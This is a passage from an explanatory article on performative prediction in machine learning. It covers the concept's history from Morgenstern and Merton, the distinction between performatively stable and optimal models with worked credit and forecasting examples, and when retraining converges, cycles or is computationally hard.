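# Performative prediction and deployed models that change the categories they learn

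## What does it mean for a prediction to change the thing it predicts?

A prediction is performative when using it changes the distribution of the data it is about. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that carries out an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Economists and sociologists have argued about performative predictions since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers took them up much later, when *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea a mathematical form.

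"Performative Prediction" opens with the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk. To use invented figures, suppose that 10 per cent of applicants of a certain kind default at the ordinary rate. A model fitted to past loans gives them a 10 per cent risk, the bank adds three points of interest because of that score, and 13 per cent now default. The score was accurate for the old loans, but it understates the risk of the new ones because the bank used it to raise their interest rate.

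*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), separates the interest-rate effect from another effect in the same bank. Customers who know that a model will judge them may change their payment patterns to look safer, and the correlations that the model learned from older customers then stop holding. The survey suggests that the bank might deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge, but describes the customers' reaction as harder to fix.

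### The distribution map

A predictive model uses the features of a case, x (here income or payment history), to predict an outcome, y (here default or repayment). Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one case, for instance by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the training data, which consists of past cases with known outcomes.

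The standard theory assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so each combination of x and y turns up as often as before. When those frequencies change, engineers call it distribution shift. A recession or a new law can cause it, but in performative prediction the model causes it.

Perdomo and colleagues express this with a distribution map, D(θ), a function that gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The quantity that matters to the bank is then

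PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)],

the average loss ℓ over cases z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ), which they call the performative risk. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data, and that double appearance is the whole difficulty: a change to θ that improves the fit also moves the data. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem shrinks back to ordinary machine learning.

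The map D does not specify how a deployed model changes the data, and it treats deployment as the only cause of change. It depends only on the current model, so the same model deployed in two different years must produce the same distribution of data. The developer normally does not know D in advance. A bank, for example, can only deploy a model and see which loans default.

A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each from digital platforms. When a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service's prediction that a road will be quiet is self-negating, because the service sends drivers onto the road and fills it up.

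### From Morgenstern to Merton

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, raised the problem in a 1928 book. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount it, he held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the outcome and so made the forecast invalid. He thought this distinguished predicting social events from predicting natural ones. According to Mises Wire's *The Origin of Games*, he also objected that historical events are too unlike one another for a statistician to group them into uniform classes. That objection would still apply even if publishing a forecast did not change the outcome.

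The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. The prophecy is false at first but causes the behaviour that makes it true, and the prophet can then cite events as proof. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentions but sets aside the "suicidal prophecy", which causes behaviour that makes it false.

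Merton's real concern was race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little work except strikebreaking. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton notes that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members.

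Such evidence is rare, because a self-fulfilling belief looks just like a correct one to the person who holds it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the believer had thought otherwise. He doubts that all of Merton's cases pass. White officials severely underfunded Black schools while claiming that Black children were less intelligent, but the claim may have been a rationalisation of hostility. If so, changing the belief would not have changed the budgets. The same test applies to a credit score. If the bank would have charged these applicants more anyway, the score did not cause their defaults.

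### Why some forecast can come true

Formal replies to Morgenstern came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction of prices could influence behaviour and still prove correct. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate behind (an underdog effect).

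Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1. The outcome depends on the forecast through a response function R, so y = R(ŷ). A forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ.

1. Consider the gap between outcome and forecast, g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ.
2. At ŷ = 0 the gap cannot be negative, since no outcome lies below 0.
3. At ŷ = 1 it cannot be positive, since no outcome lies above 1.
4. If R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, then g is continuous too, and it must equal zero somewhere on the way. At that point, y\*, the forecast and the outcome agree.

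For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the work that the fourth step does here.

In a hypothetical election, a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but complacency lowers her share by a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster publishes 60, which would have been correct if kept private, she gets 57.5. If the pollster publishes 58, she loses two points and gets exactly 58, so the forecast is correct, though it would have been wrong if kept private.

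The argument shows that a self-confirming forecast exists, but not how to find one. The pollster had to know how voters react to arrive at 58. *Price as Focal Point (2026)*, a study of election betting markets, calls the size of this effect an open empirical question, because donors and journalists respond to polls, party data and market prices at the same time. There can also be more than one self-confirming forecast. In Merton's bank, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can each come true on publication, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a forecaster should announce.

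Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. The 1982 paper *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* claimed to refute Simon, and the cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. This is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on how many people change their minds at the same forecast. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the result moves in steps of one millionth, and some forecast will be right to within one such step. If everyone reacts to the same threshold, the outcome jumps and Simon's argument fails.

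Decisions often depend on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of physicians who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed level. A stylised epidemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows how a threshold can make every published probability wrong. A government acts if the published probability of an outbreak is above one half, and the outbreak happens exactly when the government does not act. The outbreak is therefore certain if the published probability is one half or less, and does not happen if it is higher. Economists had already found similar failures in less crude settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved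 economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

One way round the epidemic case is to publish a conditional forecast, "an outbreak if the government does nothing, none if it acts", which is correct however the government responds. This works when the forecast influences events only through a decision that the forecaster can name and condition on. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest this remedy for the bank's interest rate, but it doesn't address customers who rearrange their finances for reasons of their own.

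The other way is to randomise. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers predictions that influence outcomes but not features, and proves without any continuity assumption that a forecaster who may draw the forecast at random can always be closely calibrated. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could toss a coin and announce 50 per cent on heads and 50.1 per cent on tails. Outbreaks would then follow half of the announcements, as calibration requires, but anyone who rounds to the nearest per cent would learn nothing about when to expect one. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that valid public forecasts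 are impossible, though a valid forecast may be of little use.

### Three ways to alter a category

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how the machine-learning setting differs from that of 1954. There are many individual predictions, each acting on one person, instead of one central forecast. The model may not be capable of perfect prediction, so the counterpart of y\* is weaker. It is a performatively stable model, which is only the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Predictions can also change the features, not just the outcomes, which raises the question of what exactly has changed when a category such as "defaulter" no longer looks as it did.

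A prediction can change who belongs to a category without changing what the category means. If a lender charges a borrower a higher rate because it predicts default, and the higher rate pushes the borrower into default, that borrower has defaulted by the same standard as anyone else. Sometimes the change is intended, as when a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and gives them extra help.

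In a change of evidence, the signs others use to recognise a category start or stop tracking it. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict pupils' success. The number used to indicate a household that values knowledge. Now it also picks out households that have heard about the model, and the child is no better at school than before. The survey treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it for control. It adds that performative prediction is broader, since drivers who clog a recommended road, for example, are not trying to manipulate anything.

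A single act can change both the evidence a model uses and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a credit model gives higher scores to applicants who owe little. A borrower who pays off a debt changes the evidence and probably the risk of default too, whereas one who moves the debt to a relative's name changes only the evidence.

In a change of definition, an institution redraws a category in response to the effects of earlier classifications. Suppose a bank counts a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days late. Borrowers learn the rule and pay on day 89, so the bank lowers the threshold to 60 days. Some borrowers who would not have been in default last year now are, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

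The formal theory covers changes of membership and of evidence. D(θ) is a distribution over pairs of features and outcomes, and it can shift in either component or in the relation between them, but the set of possible outcomes and the meaning of each label stay fixed. One could represent the 60-day rule by letting D record more defaults after the change, and the equations would still work. However, the data would look just as if more borrowers had stopped paying, and comparing performative risk between the old model and the new would mean comparing errors about two different things. To follow a change of definition, one has to know who made it and why. Work such as the philosopher Ian Hacking's on looping effects helps here, because it studies how classifications change the people classified until the classification itself needs revising.

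## What is a performatively stable point, and is it a good outcome?

When a deployed model stops fitting its data, engineers usually collect new data and retrain it. If the model itself changed the data, its replacement may change them again, and the engineers will have to repeat the process. They can stop once retraining returns the model already in use. Such a model is called performatively stable. It is not necessarily a good model, because each round of retraining compares models only on the data that the current one produced.

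### Stable and optimal models

The definitions need to keep apart the model that produces the data and the model under test. Perdomo and colleagues do this with the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(φ, θ) = E<sub>z∼D(φ)</sub> [ℓ(z; θ)],

which is the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. When the two are the same model, this is the performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A model θ<sub>PS</sub> is performatively stable if

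θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> DPR(θ<sub>PS</sub>, θ),

where "arg min" stands for the θ that makes the expression smallest. A model θ<sub>PO</sub> is performatively optimal if

θ<sub>PO</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> DPR(θ, θ).

Stability and optimality can be compared in a table with a row for every model a bank could deploy and a column for every model it could test on the resulting loans. Each entry is the tested model's expected loss on those loans, and the diagonal entries are the models' performative risks. A model is stable if its diagonal entry is the lowest in its row, and optimal if that entry is the lowest on the diagonal. The optimal model's performative risk can therefore never be higher than a stable model's. If deployment doesn't affect the data, all the rows are the same and both definitions give the ordinary best fit.

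A bank can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to the loans it already has. If the new model does no better on those loans, the old one is stable. The bank can't check for optimality this way, because the loans don't show how applicants would have behaved under a different model. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

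Some problems have no stable point. The epidemic described earlier has none, and neither does a similar example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which the performatively optimal forecast is one half and is wrong by one half every time. They also prove that a stable point exists if the loss is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped), the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the data move by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in the parameters. The proof does not show whether retraining finds that point.

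### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts the probability of heads as ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

For example, let X indicate which of two groups a loan applicant belongs to, and let heads mean that the applicant repays. Then μ is half the gap between the groups' repayment rates before anyone makes a forecast, θ is half the gap that the model forecasts, and ε is how strongly self-fulfilling the forecasts are, perhaps because a good score brings a cheaper loan. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2.

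Without a forecast, 70 per cent of the favoured group and 30 per cent of the other group repay. Ordinary supervised learning on those records gives θ = 0.20. Once the bank uses this model, however, repayment in the favoured group rises to 74 per cent, and the forecast of 70 is too low. Forecast and outcome agree only when θ = μ + εθ, so the stable point is

θ<sub>PS</sub> = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25.

To find the optimum, let p be the true probability and f the forecast. The expected squared error is p(1 − p), the uncertainty that no forecast can remove, plus (p − f)², the cost of missing the true probability. Substituting the coin's values gives

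PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ<sub>PO</sub> = μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. The table gives the decoupled risk for all three models, with the performative risks in bold.

| Model in use | Loss of θ = 0.20 | Loss of θ = 0.25 | Loss of θ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.20 (ordinary fit) | **0.1940** | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1900 | **0.1875** | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.33 (optimal) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | **0.1833** |

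At the stable point, the bank forecasts that 75 per cent of the favoured group will repay, and 75 per cent do, so the forecast is calibrated. But the gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, and the extra ten points exist only because the bank forecast a gap and acted on it. The bank could not discover this from its new records. Perdomo observes that when outcomes behave as if drawn from the forecaster's own predictions, the forecaster can appear to have no influence on them and simply be very good at predicting. The 75 per cent figure is a sound basis for pricing the next loan under the same policy, but it is misleading as a description of how the groups differ.

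The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent for a group in which 77 per cent repay. This exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the loss, but it also pushes repayment in the two groups further from one half, to 77 and 23 per cent, where outcomes are easier to predict. That lowers the uncertainty term by 0.0086, which is more than the exaggeration adds.

The optimal model is not stable. Its loss on the data it produces is 0.1833, but θ = 0.25 has a loss of 0.1792 on the same data, so a bank that retrained would switch to θ = 0.25. After the switch, the loss would be 0.1875 rather than 0.1792, because the new model produces less predictable data than the optimal model did.

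### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to achieve a low performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term is the loss of θ under present conditions, and lowering it is learning in the usual sense. The term in brackets is the change in loss from moving the data, and making it negative is steering. When the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the loss under present conditions rises by 0.0069, but steering lowers the loss by 0.0111, so the performative risk falls by 0.0042.

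*Performative Power* (2022) draws the distinction between a firm that optimises ex ante, against the population as it stands, and one that optimises ex post, taking the population's reaction into account. A firm can steer people only as far as its predictions can influence them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken the distinction to that between a price taker, who must accept the market's conditions, and a price maker, who can alter them. A lower loss after deployment doesn't by itself show which kind of optimisation a firm has used.

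Retraining does not account for steering. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) splits the slope of the performative risk into a learning term and a term for the data's movement, assuming that the model smoothly shifts a fixed starting distribution. The coin's slope splits the same way. At the stable point, the learning term is zero, so retraining stops, but the data-movement term is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would still reduce the performative risk.

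Steering can also understate differences. Suppose a school moves teaching time from pupils it expects to graduate to pupils it expects to fail, so that ε is −0.2 and the other numbers stay the same. The stable forecast is then 67 per cent for one group and 33 for the other, and both figures are correct. The optimal forecast is 64 and 36, which understates the gap, so the school moves less teaching time to the weaker pupils and the true gap is 34.3 points instead of 33.3. The optimal forecast is more accurate overall but leaves the weaker pupils slightly worse off, because help makes their results harder to predict.

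Cyffers and colleagues study a related situation in which classification gets harder as the deployed model gets more accurate. They connect it with regularisation, which penalises large parameters to make a model's predictions less extreme. In the school example the connection is exact, because the feedback adds 0.4θ², a standard regularisation penalty, to the loss.

### How far apart can the two be?

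Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. Their bound uses three quantities.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move. It is a number such that

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The coin's ε is its sensitivity in this sense.

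A second number, L<sub>z</sub>, is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. The third, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model for a fixed set of data. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex. For every stable point and every optimum,

‖θ<sub>PO</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖ ≤ 2L<sub>z</sub>ε / γ.

The reason is that learning and steering grow at different rates. Let d be the distance between the two models.

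1. On the stable model's data, switching to the optimal model worsens the fit by at least (γ/2)d².
2. The switch moves the data by at most εd, so steering can reduce the loss by at most L<sub>z</sub>εd.
3. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the gain from steering must cover the cost in fit: (γ/2)d² ≤ L<sub>z</sub>εd. Dividing by d gives the bound.

In the coin example, γ is 2, and L<sub>z</sub> is also 2 if θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bound on the distance is then 0.4, while the true distance is 0.083.

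*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can also be too loose to be useful. In its counterexample, each model θ produces a single data point, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The model θ = 0 is stable, but if ε is larger than γ/(2β), it has the highest performative risk of any model.

Suppose that β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75 and θ lies between −1 and 1. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards the stable point at zero. Each new model is the best fit to the current data, yet the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08. The bound places the optimum within 1.5 of the stable point, which is uninformative because every allowed model is within 1 of it. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in risk between the stable point and the optimum arbitrarily large.

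This loss is artificial, since it can be negative and doesn't measure predictive error. But the same failure can occur with squared error. Suppose that an event happens with exactly the probability p that a forecaster publishes. Every forecast is then calibrated and stable, and the performative risk is p(1 − p), which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at one half. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent has no reason in the data to change, even though that forecast has the highest risk. Perdomo proves more generally that, for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass the strictest calibration tests are always stable but can still have the highest performative risk of any in the class under comparison.

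An institution that wants the optimum has to learn how the population reacts to models it isn't yet using. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a range of models to estimate the distribution map D, then minimising the performative risk under that estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum is usually much harder than finding a stable point, because it requires exploring the whole map. A bank, for example, would have to offer loans on terms it expects to be wrong.

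### What stability leaves out

Both definitions rank models by a loss, which usually measures prediction error and not what happens to people. A default costs the lender money and makes the borrower poorer, but as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the usual training objective leaves out the harm to the borrower. For the same reason, a medical model can stay accurate while harming patients.

The optimum can be worse in this respect than a stable point. One standard model assumes that applicants change their features whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort. A lender who anticipates this will raise the threshold for acceptance so that meeting it is not worth the effort for unqualified applicants, but qualified applicants then have to spend effort to meet it too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, under a broad range of assumptions about applicants' behaviour, the performatively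 optimal rule makes this "social burden" as large as possible.

An average can also hide which group bears the errors. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which applicants can raise their scores, but one group has far more means to do so. The classifier's threshold rises to offset the inflated scores and settles at a stable point. There, the classifier is right about everyone in the better-resourced group, which makes up 70 per cent of the population, but about only 88 per cent of the other group. All its errors are rejections of qualified applicants.

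In another of their examples, people leave a service that predicts them badly. The service makes one prediction, θ, for everybody. The correct value is 1 for group *a*, which starts with 70 per cent of the users, and 0 for group *b*. The best single prediction is initially 0.7, which is less accurate for *b* than for *a*, so some of *b* leave. The next prediction is closer to 1, so more of *b* leave, and at the stable point only group *a* remains. The average loss has fallen from 0.21 to zero because everyone the service predicted badly has left. Jin and colleagues find that common remedies, such as penalising unequal losses or giving more weight to the disadvantaged group, can stop retraining from converging, and they propose alternatives that preserve stability.

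Changing a population can also help disadvantaged groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) argues that a policymaker can steer a population to reduce inequities over the long term, and in doing so can satisfy definitions of group fairness that conflict when the population is fixed. Perdomo notes that the loss can also include a wider goal, for instance by rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. The institution then has to decide openly which outcomes it wants, a decision it appears to avoid when it minimises predictive error.

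A problem can have several stable points, and the one retraining reaches may depend on where it began. In Jin and colleagues' example, if group *b* had started with 70 per cent of the users, group *a* would have disappeared instead. An exactly even split would last, with a prediction of one half and equal errors for both groups, but the slightest imbalance would tip the service towards one group or the other. The even split also has the highest average loss of any split, at 0.25.

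Choosing the stable point with the lowest loss does not always help either. In Merton's bank example, the two self-confirming forecasts are both stable and have a performative risk of zero, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one in which the bank survives.

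## When does retraining settle down, and when does it cycle?

A stable model helps a bank only if retraining reaches it. In the coin example, with μ and ε both at 0.2, it does. When the bank uses model θ, the best fit to the resulting loans is 0.2 + 0.2θ. A bank that starts with no forecast gap (θ = 0) gets 0.20 from its first fit, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round cuts the distance to the stable point, 0.25, to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles this way whenever the population reacts weakly enough. Later work, much of it from 2026, deals with stronger reactions.

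### Why differences shrink

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move, in earth mover's distance, per unit of change in the model. When the bank replaces θ = 0.20 with θ = 0.25, repayment rises from 74 to 75 per cent in the favoured group and falls by one percentage point in the other. One outcome in a hundred switches between default and repayment, a distance of one, so the earth mover's distance is 0.01, which is 0.2 times the 0.05 change in θ.

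Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Writing ∇ℓ for the slope of the loss as θ changes, the condition is

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Smoothness, β, limits how fast that slope can change when a data point moves:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

The same limit applies when the model moves and the data point stays put. For the coin, β and γ are both 2.

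Now suppose that a developer deploys two models a distance d apart and retrains from each.

1. The two sets of data differ by at most εd.
2. At the best fit to the first set, the average loss on that set has a slope of zero. On the second set, the slope at the same point is at most βεd.
3. The slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from a best fit. The best fit to the second set therefore lies within βεd/γ of the best fit to the first.

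If G(θ) is the best fit to the data that θ produces, this means

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

When ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining doesn't move the stable point, so every other model moves towards it. There can be only one stable point, because retraining would leave two where they were and the distance between them would not shrink. Merton's bank has two self-confirming forecasts, so its ρ must be at least 1.

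Perdomo and colleagues show that if retraining starts at a distance d₀ from the stable point, about log(d₀/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds are enough to come within δ of it. In the coin example, ρ is 0.2, and the bank gets from 0 to within 0.001 of 0.25 in four rounds. If ρ were 0.99, closing the same gap could take about 550 rounds.

Retraining can still settle down when ρ is above 1. Suppose a bank's model attracts many new applicants who default at exactly the rates it predicts. The data change a lot, so ε is large, but the best-fitting model stays the same.

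Developers can add a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ and so lowers ρ, but the penalty also moves the stable point. Adding θ² to the coin's loss moves the stable point from 0.25 to 0.11. There, the bank forecasts that 61 per cent of the favoured group will repay, but 72 per cent do.

### Swings and thresholds

Some feedback makes retraining overshoot. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that predicts how long a trip will take. Drivers take the road when the predicted time is short, which slows traffic, and avoid it when the predicted time is long. On a dry day the trip takes μ − ε(f − μ) minutes, where μ is now the usual time and f is the predicted time.

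Suppose the usual trip takes 30 minutes, ε is 0.5, and the service first predicts 40 minutes. Drivers stay away, and the trip takes 25. The service retrains and predicts 25, which attracts drivers, so the next trip takes 32.5. The following trips take about 28.8 and 30.6 minutes, and the times settle toward 30. In this example ρ equals ε. If ε were 1, the forecasts would alternate between 40 and 20 forever. If it were 1.2, the swings would grow, with trips of about 18, 44 and 13 minutes.

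Retraining can also cycle when the population hardly reacts, if the loss isn't strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. Because the loss is linear in θ, it is lowest at −1 if y is positive and at 1 if y is negative. From any starting point except zero, retraining therefore jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

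Thresholds cause a different failure. In another of the paper's examples, the model is a single forecast, θ, between 0 and 1, with squared-error loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That produces the outcome 0, so the next retraining changes it back, and the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The forecasts 0.499 and 0.500 are only 0.001 apart, but their outcomes differ by 1, so ε would have to be at least 1,000. Closer pairs on either side of one half would require still larger values, so no finite ε is large enough.

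Thresholds are common because a prediction is usually a number, while the decision that follows is often yes or no. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which use a cutoff on the predicted chance of graduating to decide who gets extra help. Two pupils with almost the same score can then be treated differently.

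The disruption depends on how many cases cross the threshold together, as with the voters in Simon's elections. If pupils' scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff, whereas in the epidemic everybody crosses at once.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

If ρ is above 1 but the data still respond continuously, a stable model exists under the conditions given earlier, but no method, including retraining, is likely to find it efficiently in every case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is just above 1.

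PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. Solving one is like starting at the beginning of a one-way path in an enormous network. The path must end somewhere, but following it step by step could take impractically long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all games, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

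The proof uses a loss for which the best fit to a data point is the point itself. If model θ produces the data point g(θ), retraining replaces θ with g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g, where g(θ) = θ. Anagnostides and colleagues can therefore build a hard problem into the population's response. They start from a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let g move only a small fraction of the way from θ to T(θ). This g has the same fixed points as T, but its small steps keep ρ barely above 1. Small steps also make it easier for a model to look almost stable when it is still far from a solution, so when ρ is close to 1, the proof works only for fine tolerances.

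A model is δ-stable if no other model has a loss more than δ lower on the data that the first model produces. Finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001. This is true even for squared error and data that change linearly with the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also found an efficient method that works when ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a margin proportional to δ⁴.

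Another of their results doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the population only by submitting a model and receiving the best fit to the resulting data, then in the worst case the number of submissions it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases, and real borrowers may respond in much simpler ways. It is still unknown how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard model, where applicants adjust their features at a fixed cost. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier than in the worst cases. They prove that the problem is PPAD-hard when the institution can also change the cost of gaming its classifier, for instance by auditing applicants.

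### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo get round both the missing stable points and the hard searches by letting an institution draw its model at random from a mixture, M. A mixture is δ-stable if no single model θ′ would have done better by more than δ on the data that the mixture produces:

E<sub>θ∼M</sub> [DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ min<sub>θ′</sub> E<sub>θ∼M</sub> [DPR(θ, θ′)] + δ.

They find such mixtures with no-regret algorithms, which come from online learning. In each round, an algorithm chooses a model, and the data then determine the model's loss. The algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single fixed model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero for any data, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model. This guarantee also covers a population that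 reacts to predictions, because such an opponent could pick the same data that the population produces.

To prove this, suppose the algorithm has deployed models θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub> and evaluated each on the data it produced. By the definition of regret, their average loss exceeds that of any fixed model on the same data by at most Regret<sub>T</sub>/T. If the institution redeploys one of these T models at random, the new data come from the same distributions. Apart from sampling error, which averages out, the comparison with a fixed model is unchanged, so the mixture is δ-stable with δ = Regret<sub>T</sub>/T. The proof holds for any ρ and doesn't require D(θ) to be continuous.

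For a strongly convex loss, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest round, is a no-regret algorithm. In the trip example with ε = 1, a service that does this predicts 40, 20 and then 30 minutes, and stays at 30. Farina and Perdomo argue that this helps explain why common training methods don't set off runaway feedback loops. However, their guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all those used so far, whereas a developer would normally deploy the last one.

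A stable mixture may achieve little, as the epidemic example shows. In the table, a forecaster starts at zero and retrains every year, and an outbreak occurs whenever the forecast is one half or less.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from last year only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast from all past years | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
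| Outbreak under either method | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

When the model is retrained on all the past data, its forecasts settle around one half and the squared error falls from 1 to about a quarter. No fixed forecast would do better on these outcomes, so the mixture approaches stability. Farina and Perdomo note that it also approaches the performative optimum in this type of example. But outbreaks still come every other year, and the forecasts give little indication of which years will have them.

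The forecaster can't replace this mixture with its average either. The eight forecasts in the second row average 0.54. If the forecaster published 0.54 every year, the government would always act and there would never be an outbreak, so the best-fitting forecast would be zero.

A stable mixture, like a stable model, can have a high performative risk. The guarantee assumes that people respond to the model drawn. If they learn about the lottery and respond to its odds instead, the data may be different. Two pupils with identical records may receive different scores because the school drew different models for them, which the school might find hard to defend.

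A nearly stable mixture is guaranteed to exist only if the loss is also convex. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, with values between 0 and 1, for which every mixture misses stability by at least a quarter. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the networks behind most modern AI systems.

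### How many deployments?

Institutions often have plenty of data but few chances to change the model in use. Farina and Perdomo imagine a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

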